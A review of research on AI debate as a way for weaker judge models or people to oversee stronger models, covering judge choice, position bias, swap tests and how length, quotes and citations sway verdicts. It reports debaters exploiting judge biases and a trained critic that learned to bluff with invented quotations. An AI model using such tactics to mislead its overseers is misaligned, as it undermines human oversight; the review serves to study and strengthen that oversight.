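But a judge can reach 88% here by accepting every answer it is given. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical procedure called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. With today's mostly truthful models, OpenTrust would beat any procedure that relies on a weak judge, although it involves no oversight. Kenton and colleagues' judges behaved much like this, since the consultant convinced them about equally whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

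Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 88 right. A judge that always trusts the model approves all 100 answers, so its accuracy is 88%. Now suppose that a judge of open debates is right 76% of the time, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. It approves about 67 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. This judge is less accurate overall, but 96% of the answers it approves are right, compared with 88% for the trusting judge. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, the trusting judge rewards all 12 wrong answers.

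The real trade-off was less favourable to debate than in this example, because judges of open debates were less accurate when the protagonist was wrong. The questions a protagonist gets wrong are probably harder than average. Still, judges caught far more wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, though they also rejected somewhat more right ones. Debate is therefore better for finding out when a model is wrong, but someone who only wants an answer from a model that is usually right should trust the model.

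Elasky and colleagues found a similar benefit with newer models, in an experiment where no model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge saw both the problem and the solution, so nothing was hidden from it. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, including one with Claude Opus 4.6 arguing and Opus 4.5 judging. In those three, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. In those, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat its criticism without checking it.

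Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would replace accuracy with a measure of how much a model gains by telling the truth. They have a model argue for the right answer and, separately, for the wrong one. After each argument, they record how probable the judge thinks the answer it supports is. The score is the logarithm of the probability for the right answer minus the logarithm of the probability for the wrong one. If the judge gives 0.8 to the right answer and 0.6 to the wrong one, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The score is zero for a judge that always believes the model, however often the model is right. This makes the score a better guide than accuracy to what training would encourage.

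They tried the measure on 100 arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and some debaters using a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate had the highest score. Consultancy scored lower than a judge working alone, so the consultant's conversation with the judge seems to have done more harm than good. This was a small demonstration on easy problems, but it suggests that debate's lead is not just due to how often experimenters make the consultant argue for a wrong answer.

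### Whether the gain persists with newer models

The experiments that included all three baselines date from 2024, and their models are now old. It is uncertain whether current models would show the same gain, because the later experiments most similar to Khan and colleagues' were designed to measure other things. Reedi and colleagues compared debaters selected for winning with debaters selected for helping the judge, so both groups debated. Their Qwen 2.5 models also date from 2024.

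*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rated many models as judges and as debaters, using a procedure based on Kenton and colleagues'. On QuALITY, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at misleading the judge when they were debaters. On BoolQ, capability made little difference in either role. The QuALITY result is encouraging for plans to use stronger judges. But a more capable model may also be better at answering the question without the debate, so a rising success rate does not show that the debate helped.

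The clearest recent case of a hidden text is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which models argued over who committed the crime in detective stories that the 369 human judges had not read. Rewriting one side's arguments to exploit common biases, without changing the facts of the story, moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The study measures how far rhetoric can sway judges, but it can't show whether they would have done worse without a debate, because all of them read one. The 8.6-point figure may also overstate the effect of rhetoric in general, because the study used only rewritten arguments that had already changed at least one model's verdict.

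In other recent experiments, nothing is hidden from the judge, and the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions on which two models disagreed. Judges were right 49.2% of the time after an ordinary debate, and 62.1% of the time when the two models could change their minds and worked together to find the source of their disagreement.

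These results provide little evidence about hidden texts, where the judge has much more to learn from the debaters. The gain probably persists for a text the judge has never seen, because a more capable judge still cannot know what happens in an unfamiliar story, and stronger debaters have tended to quote more accurately. QuALITY is becoming less suitable for testing this. The dataset has been public since 2021 and its science-fiction stories for much longer, so a current model is more likely than GPT-4-Turbo to have memorized them. That would raise the no-text baseline and leave less room for debate to improve accuracy. A convincing repeat would need new stories and a new no-text baseline for each judge.

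## Choosing a judge model and improving its verdicts

How much a debate helps depends on the model that judges it. Khan and colleagues gave identical transcripts to several judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate regardless of which debaters wrote the transcripts. Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic, was less accurate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, was the least accurate of the three. In consultancy, more capable judges did hardly any better, probably because a good judge can compare the opposing arguments in a debate, while a consultant gives it only one side.

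Khan and colleagues advise using a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo, partly for practical reasons. With GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude as judge, they often got confusing results, especially on small sets of questions, because weaker judges were swayed by trivial features of an argument. GPT-4-Turbo also separated good debaters from bad ones more clearly, so the researchers could tell sooner whether a change to the procedure had helped.

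### How weak a judge can be

A judge weaker than GPT-4-Turbo can still gain from a hidden-text debate. In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 did, but Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, did not. On tasks where nothing was hidden, Gemma 7B was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. The researchers concluded that it was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments.

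A judge that cannot tell which argument is better chooses more or less at random. This doesn't lower its accuracy on QuALITY, because without the story it was guessing anyway. But when nothing is hidden from the judge, a debate can make it less accurate than it was beforehand. Carro and colleagues found this when they had Gemma-3-4B, a newer model from the same family, choose between two statements about science or technology. It was right 72.3% of the time before the debate and 47.5% afterwards.

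Jiang and colleagues also used Gemma-3-4B as the judge, on questions where exactly one of the two debaters had the right answer, so choosing between them at random would score 50%. After the debates, Gemma-3-4B scored between 41% and 52% on each of six sets of questions. This was well above its score without help, but only because the debaters had narrowed the choice to two answers.

A judge does not have to be good at answering the questions itself. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the visual puzzles, yet a critic improved its verdicts on a stronger model's solutions. Another judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, could solve 59% of the programming problems, but a critic did not improve its verdicts. It seems to have mattered more whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, though five pairs of models are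 too few to establish a rule and the two tasks are not equally hard. In a hidden-text debate, the debaters always know more than the judge, so the limit is more likely to be how well the judge weighs what they write.

### How many rounds to show the judge

Weak judges also do badly with long debates. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's held steady. The researchers attribute the drop to the weaker model's inability to deliberate over a growing transcript.

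They also suspected that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the rounds go on. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate the possible versions of each argument, it gave the wrong side a lower chance of winning in later rounds than in earlier ones. This is weak evidence about complete debates, because GPT-4-Turbo rated each version against a stock reply instead of the opponent's real argument.

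Later experiments without a hidden text have had mixed results on whether more rounds help. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving only the proposed solution and the critic's first response. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases.

In their 2026 training experiments on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues found that a weak judge can need the extra round, in which the solver answers the critic. They weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the rebuttal, this judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

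The type of debate may explain why the extra round helped this judge and not GPT-3.5-Turbo. During training, the critic had learned to bluff, sometimes by inventing quotations from the solution, and a rebuttal let the solver object. In a hidden-text debate, the quote check already exposes invented quotations, so there is less for a rebuttal to correct. One or two rounds therefore seem a sensible starting point when a weak judge oversees a hidden-text debate, at least until the debaters are trained too.

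### Taking several votes

A simple way to improve a judge is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. With GPT-4-Turbo, three votes raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in Khan and colleagues' debates, removing 19% of the errors, and more votes did not raise it further. The judge reasoned before each verdict, and the researchers raised its temperature setting to make its output vary more between votes. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

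These figures imply that a single vote was right about 79% of the time. If three such votes were independent, the majority would be right this often:

3 × 0.79² − 2 × 0.79³ ≈ 0.89

That would be a gain of 10 points, but the actual gain was less than half that because all three votes came from the same model reading the same transcript. Voting removes mistakes that change from one reading to the next, but it can't help when an argument misleads the judge every time.

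*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of different judge models was barely better than its best member, and sometimes worse, because models tend to make the same mistakes. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights. Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked.

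Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from voting among model judges, although voting helped their human judges. Panels of seven models were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Requiring a consensus was worse than voting. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion without a forced consensus raised the accuracy of mixed-model panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of seven copies of one model. As in the human experiment, about half of these judges started with a false belief, so the panels had more to disagree about than usual. Judges that haven't read a story but hold no false belief about it may behave differently.

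### Worked examples and fine-tuning

Khan and colleagues also tried showing the judge some finished debates, each with the right answer, before the one it had to decide. These examples came from the human debates of Michael and colleagues. Four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did not improve and got worse as the number of examples grew. Debates that human judges had decided wrongly were no better as examples than a random selection.

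In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave their judges up to six examples and found no significant improvement. They used different models and a wider range of tasks than Khan and colleagues, who themselves found that the benefit levelled off or reversed after four examples. The 6-point gain is therefore probably close to the most that examples can add, and a new judge should be expected to gain less.

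Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples, can do more for a weak judge. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 of the human debates. They first deleted the human judge's final comment from each transcript, because it often revealed which answer the judge was leaning towards. Training the model to output only the letter of the right answer made it about as accurate as Claude 2.1. Training it to also imitate the human judge's reasoning made it less accurate. The researchers argue that deliberation is hard for language models, and that copying human reasoning stops them from learning to do it effectively.

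Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than judge debates, and they suggest fine-tuning judges for the task. Later work has used fine-tuned judges without isolating their benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment on QuALITY with a fine-tuned judge whose confidence matched how often it was right. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

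### Letting the judge reason before it answers

Language models usually do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first. Kenton and colleagues were surprised to find in 2024 that doing so either made no significant difference to their judges' accuracy or reduced it. They suggested that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning may disregard the debaters', which could be better.

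This explanation assumes that the judge would otherwise make good use of what the debaters write. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. When weak judges saw the reasoning behind an answer, they were easily swayed by its mere presence and fluency, and often overrated wrong answers. A weak judge might sometimes do better by paying less attention to the debaters.

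Models trained to reason at length before they answer seem to make better judges. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Alibaba's small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. The table shows how each method affected the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Method | Gain in average accuracy (points) | Computation compared with a plain verdict |
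|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the verdict | 10.5 | 1.8 times |
| Seven worked examples | 4.5 | 8.2 times |
| Combining several verdicts | 0.9 | 3 times |

Reasoning improved accuracy most on the harder categories. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on reasoning problems and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat questions, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the difficult chat questions even with reasoning.

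A RewardBench judge can see everything, so it has more to reason about than the judge of a hidden-text debate. According to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), reasoning helps most when the judge has to check something step by step, as in mathematics or code. It makes little difference to factual recall and short answers, and can do harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. The debate judge can't work out the answer itself, but it can check whether a quote supports the claim attached to it and whether the opponent has answered it, so reasoning should help somewhat, though probably by less than 10 points.

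Reasoning before the verdict may matter most for weaker judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent judges were when they had to give a verdict without explaining it. On hard items, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. This doesn't show that the weaker models' verdicts became less accurate, since a judge can be consistently wrong. But together with the RewardBench results, it suggests leaving reasoning on for a small current model unless a test on debates shows that it hurts.

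### Asking the debaters to resolve their disagreement

If a weak judge cannot decide between two arguments, the models could try to settle the question first. Jiang and colleagues propose a collaborative procedure called disagreement resolution, which lasts up to five turns. In each turn, both models look for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

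The questions came from GPQA and two similar sets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were worse at the subjects than the models they were judging, but no text was hidden from them.

When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 argued, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. This is only weak evidence for limiting debate to capable judges, because Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges on each dataset by how well they did alone, and some of the differences were tiny. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.6% alone and Gemma-3-4B 26.2%, yet Gemma-3-4B gained 15.9 points from disagreement resolution and GPT-4o-mini only 3.6.

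The procedure also left the judge little to decide, because the two models agreed by the end in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The judges' 62.1% accuracy was still slightly below the 64.6% that the better model in each pair averaged by itself. With debate, judges were right 49.2% of the time, about what a coin toss between the two answers would give, compared with 57.0% when they read two separate cases with no exchange between them. Evidently, the judges could not follow these debates, and it helped to have the models agree on an answer first.

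That is reasonable if both models are trying to find the truth, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but debate is meant to work even when one of them is not. If the text is hidden from the judge and the models agree, the judge would also miss the quotes that an opponent would have produced against the agreed answer. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure on QuALITY, where a judge would need some way to tell a well-founded agreement from a shared mistake.

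### Piloting a candidate judge

No published threshold says which current models are good enough to judge a hidden-text debate, so each candidate needs a trial. The following procedure draws on the experiments above:

1. Collect about 400 questions with known answers, on texts the candidate is unlikely to have seen. At an accuracy of 76%, this gives a margin of error of about 4 points. Measure the no-text and full-text baselines, and reject a candidate that does badly even with the full text.
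2. Generate the debates once, using the debaters that the finished system will use. Give every candidate the same transcripts, with the answers in both orders.
3. Record the verdict after one, two and three rounds, and keep the shortest debate that does as well as the longest.
4. Compare the result with the no-text baseline and with two separate consultancies. If the judge stays near 50%, try a stronger model before adjusting the instructions. If nothing is hidden from the judge, also check that the debaters are better than it is at recognising wrong answers, as Elasky and colleagues recommend.
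5. Try reasoning, then four worked examples, then three votes, adding one at a time. Choose between them on half the questions and confirm the choice on the other half, because gains of 4 to 6 points can easily arise by chance.
6. Read the debates that the judge got wrong. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly. In such cases the debater needs improving more than the judge does.

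## Detecting and correcting a judge's preference for one position

Anyone testing a new judge should show it the answers in both orders, because many models favour an answer for where it appears, a tendency called position bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language models as judges, found that most of them preferred whichever answer came first. Debaters can exploit a judge's preference for longer arguments, but they don't choose their own position, so the experimenter can stop position bias from favouring either side on average.

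### Answers, arguments and the last word

Position can mean three things in a debate: the order of the two answers below the question, usually labeled A and B; the order of the arguments on the page; and, if the debaters take turns, which one speaks last. The last speaker can respond to an argument without facing a reply.

The order of the answers and the order of the arguments usually change together. In Khan and colleagues' transcripts, Debater A defends answer A and comes first in every round. In Kenton and colleagues', a debater called Alice always defends the first answer, and her argument comes before Bob's. We therefore can't tell from either study whether a judge prefers the first answer in the list or the first argument it reads. The correction is the same in both cases, because a single swap reverses both orders.

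Speaking last is a separate matter, because it changes what the debaters write. Kenton and colleagues compared their usual simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which Bob could read Alice's latest argument before writing his own. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant. However, average accuracy is a poor test of this. If the last speaker is right half the time, a judge that favours the last speaker gains accuracy on the questions where that speaker is right, which offsets most of what it loses on the others. Counting how often Bob wins would be more informative.

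An experimenter who wants to tell the three effects apart could run these comparisons:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | The order of the two answers in the question | The arguments and their order |
| Order of the arguments | Which argument comes first in each round | The order of the answers |
| Speaking last | Which debater writes second, in a new debate | The order of the answers |

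The last comparison also changes the order of the arguments on the page, so the experimenter would have to subtract the effect found in the second comparison.

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that models judging debates preferred particular labels as well as particular positions. GPT-3.5 favoured the side arguing for the motion even after the researchers shuffled the labels, perhaps because it tends to agree with whatever statement is being debated. Swapping positions would not remove this preference.

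### How position bias changes the score

Suppose that a judge picks the first answer regardless of the arguments with probability 0.2, and otherwise judges the debate with 85% accuracy. Its score depends on where the right answer is:

- Right answer first: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 88%
- Right answer second: 0.8 × 0.85 = 68%
- Average of the two: 78%

More generally, if *b* is the probability of choosing by position and *a* is the accuracy otherwise, the gap between the two orders is *b*, and the average is:

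average accuracy = *a* − *b*(*a* − ½)

The bias costs this judge 7 points. It would cost a judge that was guessing nothing, because *a* would be ½.

If the experimenter always put the right answer first, the judge would score 88%, which is 10 points above its average over both orders and 3 points above what it would score without the bias. The no-text baseline would also be wrong, since a judge guessing with the same bias would score 60% instead of 50%.

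### The swap test

To find the bias, the experimenter gives the judge the same debate twice, the second time with the answers and arguments in the opposite order. If the judge in the example forms the same opinion of the arguments both times, 100 debates will turn out like this:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Debates |
|---|---|
| The right answer both times | 68 |
| The wrong answer both times | 12 |
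| Whichever answer came first, both times | 20 |

In the remaining 20 debates, the judge changed its answer when the order was swapped. In the other 80, it gave the same answer both times, and 85% of those answers were right. Each reversed debate has one right verdict and one wrong one, so the average accuracy over both orders is still 78%.

Real judges also change their minds at random, so not every reversal is a sign of bias. Random changes should favour the first and second positions about equally often, while a biased judge's reversals mostly favour one of them. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the cases in which order affected three judges' comparisons on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries:

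| Judge | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave far fewer order-dependent verdicts, and these were split more evenly between the two positions, so noise probably explains many of them.

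If the judge scores how much better one side is, the swap can also separate its preference for an answer from its preference for a position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores a verdict from +2, when the first response is much better, to −2, when the second is. Suppose a judge gives +2 when a particular answer comes first and 0, a tie, after the swap. Half the difference between the scores is its preference for the answer, (2 − 0)/2 = 1. Half their sum is its preference for the first position, (2 + 0)/2 = 1. So half of the original +2 came from position. The method is less reliable near the ends of the scale because the judge cannot give a score beyond +2 or −2.

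Swapping the debaters' positions in a transcript is easy only if the text does not reveal the original order. Khan and colleagues left the letters A and B and the opponent's name out of their debaters' instructions, so that a program could rearrange a finished transcript without rewriting the arguments. A judge who asked questions during the debate might address a debater by name or letter, so they had to rerun those debates in the other order. A sequential debate would also have to be rerun, because otherwise the judge would read a reply before the argument it answers.

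### How biased the 2024 judges were

Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias of the judges they tested in every procedure, including debate. They suggest that it may have been guessing because it could not deliberate well. GPT-4-Turbo was less biased, but the order of the answers still changed some of its verdicts.

Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B. They expected it to be close to 50% whenever a swap changed the verdict. Average confidence was lower for reversed verdicts, but in some cases the model was more than 98% confident while contradicting itself. They report this for "25% of the total cases", which probably means a quarter of the reversals but could mean a quarter of all the debates. High confidence in a single verdict therefore doesn't show that the verdict would stay the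 same after a swap.

They would have preferred to measure confidence with GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes it an assistant, because its probabilities should have been better calibrated. But their prompt for this asked for only a letter, and GPT-4-Base always chose A. A judge that does this would score 100% if the right answer always came first and 50% if it came first half the time.

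Kenton and colleagues also found position bias in many of their judges, and it was often greater in debate than in the other procedures. This may be because a debate has two sets of arguments to order, as well as two answers. Their instructions reminded every judge that the order of the answers was random and should not influence its choice, so a reminder is evidently not enough to remove the bias.

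### Position bias in people

Khan and colleagues call their human judges' position bias minimal, unlike the models', in a figure caption and again in a passage on correcting the bias. But in their main discussion of position bias, they say that people and GPT-4-Turbo were similarly biased. In both accounts, people were more biased when they had only the question and answers. The 47 questions were too few to measure a small difference precisely. It seems safest to conclude that the human judges had little position bias in debates, but not that they had less than GPT-4-Turbo.

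The human judges in Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories favoured the first speaker, even though speaking last might seem to be an advantage. They were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where no arguments had been rewritten to exploit a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. That comparison had a sample of only 72, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is too large to be due to chance.

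Under the worked model, a gap of 43 points means that the judges chose the first speaker 43% of the time regardless of the arguments. Their accuracy the rest of the time would be 0.32 ÷ 0.57, or 56%, which is little better than guessing. Perhaps the arguments left many judges undecided, and they defaulted to the first speaker. Speaking order also had a larger effect than the rhetoric the study set out to test. The side with the rewritten arguments won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, a 17-point difference that is about twice the 8.6-point effect of the rewriting.

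A person can't judge the same debate in both orders for the swap test, because they will remember it the second time. The experimenter has to show the two orders to different people and compare the groups. This reveals the average bias but not which verdicts depended on it.

### Newer judge models

Position bias varies widely among recent models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for which the judge picks the better of two responses. The paper scored each judge by how far the first response's share of wins was from one half. The judge in the worked model, which picks the first response 60% of the time, would score 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125, and Qwen 3 8B 0.192. Frontier models and those trained to reason were generally less biased than small and cheap ones.

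This is a reason to suspect a small judge, but capability does not reliably predict position bias. *The Format is the Filter* found that two of its three judges, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, had similarly small preferences for the second position, while the third, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, based its verdicts mainly on a preference for the first. It found no clear relation between bias and capability, and three judges would be too few to establish one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that speaking order affected GPT-4o more than the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B.

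The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second position when comparing summaries in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it usually preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so a published figure for a model may not apply when that model judges debates.

An overall position bias near zero can also be misleading, because a judge may favour the first position on some questions and the second on others. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first response on 17 of the 29 questions, which is consistent with chance, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports significant position effects on 24 of the individual questions for both models.

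All of these measurements except Rahman and colleagues' come from ordinary comparisons of two responses. Hidden-text debates may produce more bias. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. When two copies of the same model argue for the right answer and a tempting wrong one, a judge that cannot read the story will often see their arguments as close in quality.

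### Whether to randomise or swap

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate in both orders, and warn that accuracy could otherwise be inflated. Kenton and colleagues tried this and found no significant change in average accuracy, slightly less variation, and as strong a preference for one position as before. They concluded that randomising the order is enough.

The two groups compared swapping with different baselines. In Khan and colleagues' single-order runs, the right answer always came first, as they told Kenton and colleagues privately. The judge in the worked model would score 88% in such a run and 78% over both orders, so swapping would remove 10 points of inflation. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order in their single-order runs. The same judge would score about 78% in those runs, so swapping would leave its score about the same. Each group's recommendation therefore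 makes sense for its own design. Khan and colleagues' main results average over both orders, so they do not contain this inflation.

Kenton and colleagues' test also could not show the other benefit of swapping, identifying unreliable verdicts, because they generated a new debate for the second order instead of rearranging the first one. If the verdict changed, the new arguments could have been the cause.

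Randomising the order of the answers is enough for someone who wants only an average, such as a comparison between debate and consultancy. It adds no cost, and other evaluations do it too. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used judges to rank responses from five models. With no position preference, each position would have come top 20% of the time, but the shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, so the researchers randomised the order for every call to the judge. With a small set of questions, putting the right answer first in exactly half of them is better than tossing a coin for each. If chance put it first in 30 of 47 questions, the judge in the worked model would gain almost 3 points.

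Swapping makes the average more precise, but judging additional debates improves precision more. With 400 debates, each judged once in a random order, the margin of error for the judge in the worked model is about 4.1 points. Judging each debate again in the swapped order reduces it to 3.4, while judging 400 new debates instead reduces it to 2.9. However, new debates can take a lot of compute, especially if the debaters write 16 versions of every argument, whereas a swap needs only one more verdict.

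Swapping is worth the extra verdict whenever someone will act on individual results. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which used a model to compare answers from different search systems, counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. Under that rule, the judge in the worked model would decide 80 debates out of 100 and get 68 of them right. The other 20 could go to a stronger judge or a person, and getting 18 of those right would raise overall accuracy from 78% to 86%. The 12 consistent mistakes would remain, because swapping cannot detect an argument that misleads the judge in both orders.

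If the judge gives probabilities, the experimenter can average them over the two orders. A judge that gives 98% to whichever answer comes first will give each answer an average of 50%, which correctly shows no preference for either answer. Developers can also train a judge to be less biased. The survey describes methods that reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as for being correct. Both rewards are necessary, since a judge could be perfectly consistent by always choosing the longer answer.

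## Testing whether the judge is swayed by the look of evidence

A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders may still favour the side with the longer argument, more quotations, more "verified" labels or a reference to a source, regardless of whether any of these supports the answer. These cues often accompany good evidence, but a debater can also supply them without it.

A judge's accuracy alone will not show whether it has this habit. On QuALITY, the debater with the right answer probably has more to quote, so a judge that merely counted verified quotes might do fairly well. It would start to fail once debaters learned to supply genuine but irrelevant quotes. To distinguish a careful judge from one that counts quotes, an experimenter has to change the number of verified quotes without changing how well they support the answer, or the reverse.

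### Unverified quotes and longer arguments

Khan and colleagues had to rewrite their judge's instructions because model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes even after being told not to. They classify this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what someone tells it.

Human judges rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting the right answer because its quote failed the check. Unverified quotes from the honest side contributed to 3% of their errors in consultancies and to none in debates.

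The model judges also favoured longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues let debaters revise their arguments after criticism, the revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so the researchers could not tell whether they were any better. They then ran a tournament on 291 questions, in which they told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Elo ratings rose with the number of words.

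The researchers concluded that judges prefer longer arguments even when they are worse. The tournament doesn't quite establish this, because a 300-word argument has room for more quotes and fuller explanations as well as padding, so a judge that weighed the evidence perfectly might also have preferred the longer arguments. Giving both sides the same word limit is sensible either way, but it doesn't show whether padding would sway the judge.

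One trial with human judges compared arguments of 80–110 words with arguments of 300–350. Human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in all the trials with GPT-4 debaters, including this one, so length made little difference to how often people were right. Both debaters had the same word limit, so the trial can't show whether a person would favour the longer of two arguments. In a survey of 16 of the judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge.

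### Why quote counts do not settle the question

Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters repeated their quotes more. Every model they tried also used more verified quotes when the researchers selected the best of several versions of each argument or had the model revise it after criticism.

The same pattern would appear whether quotes win votes by their look or the judge reads every quote with care. A more capable model finds more relevant passages, copies them more accurately and argues better. A longer quotation usually gives the judge more of the story. Besides, the researchers wanted the judge to trust verified quotes.

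Two results suggest that the judge did more than count quotes. Claude used more quotes than GPT-4-Turbo but had lower ratings, although its quotes were shorter and a larger share of them failed the check. And GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate as a judge when the debaters could only quote. Without using the content of the quotes, it could have done well only if the correct side happened to supply more or longer ones.

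The evidence about people is no clearer. In the same survey, 81% of the human judges said they relied mostly on quotes, and Parrish and colleagues had found that an answer got more votes with each extra snippet. Either finding could occur whether people read the quotes or just counted them.

A quote count can also rise without any new evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a consultant repeated itself more as training went on, until most of the quotes in its second speech came from its first. Rahman and colleagues tried to discourage this by telling debaters they would lose points for citing the same verified evidence in every round. Quote counts should therefore include each passage only once.

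### References and labels that move a verdict

Outside debate, researchers have manipulated the cues directly. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) defines authority bias as a judge's tendency to be swayed by authoritative references. It tested for this bias with book citations, website references and quotes from famous people, following a method from Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024).

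References do not always make a text more convincing to a model, though. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models two web passages with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with. They had another model edit one of the passages. Adding scientific references had no effect or made the passage less convincing, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question made the model agree with it much more often. The paper contrasts this with people, who tend to care about references, but its evidence about people comes from earlier studies.

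This suggests that a debater might also gain by saying that a quote directly answers the question, whether or not it does.

Statements of authority can also sway models trained to reason at length. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added such statements to wrong answers. On questions of preference, the models' accuracy stayed fairly stable, and on one dataset it rose by 8%, perhaps because the statement made the model check the answer again. The models were easier to sway on factual questions. That result is more relevant here, since a hidden-text debate concerns facts that the judge cannot look up.

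A citation can also make a model doubt a claim. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. Invented citations led every model to make more errors about true claims. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. On false claims, Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini made fewer errors when they saw an invented citation, while two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more.

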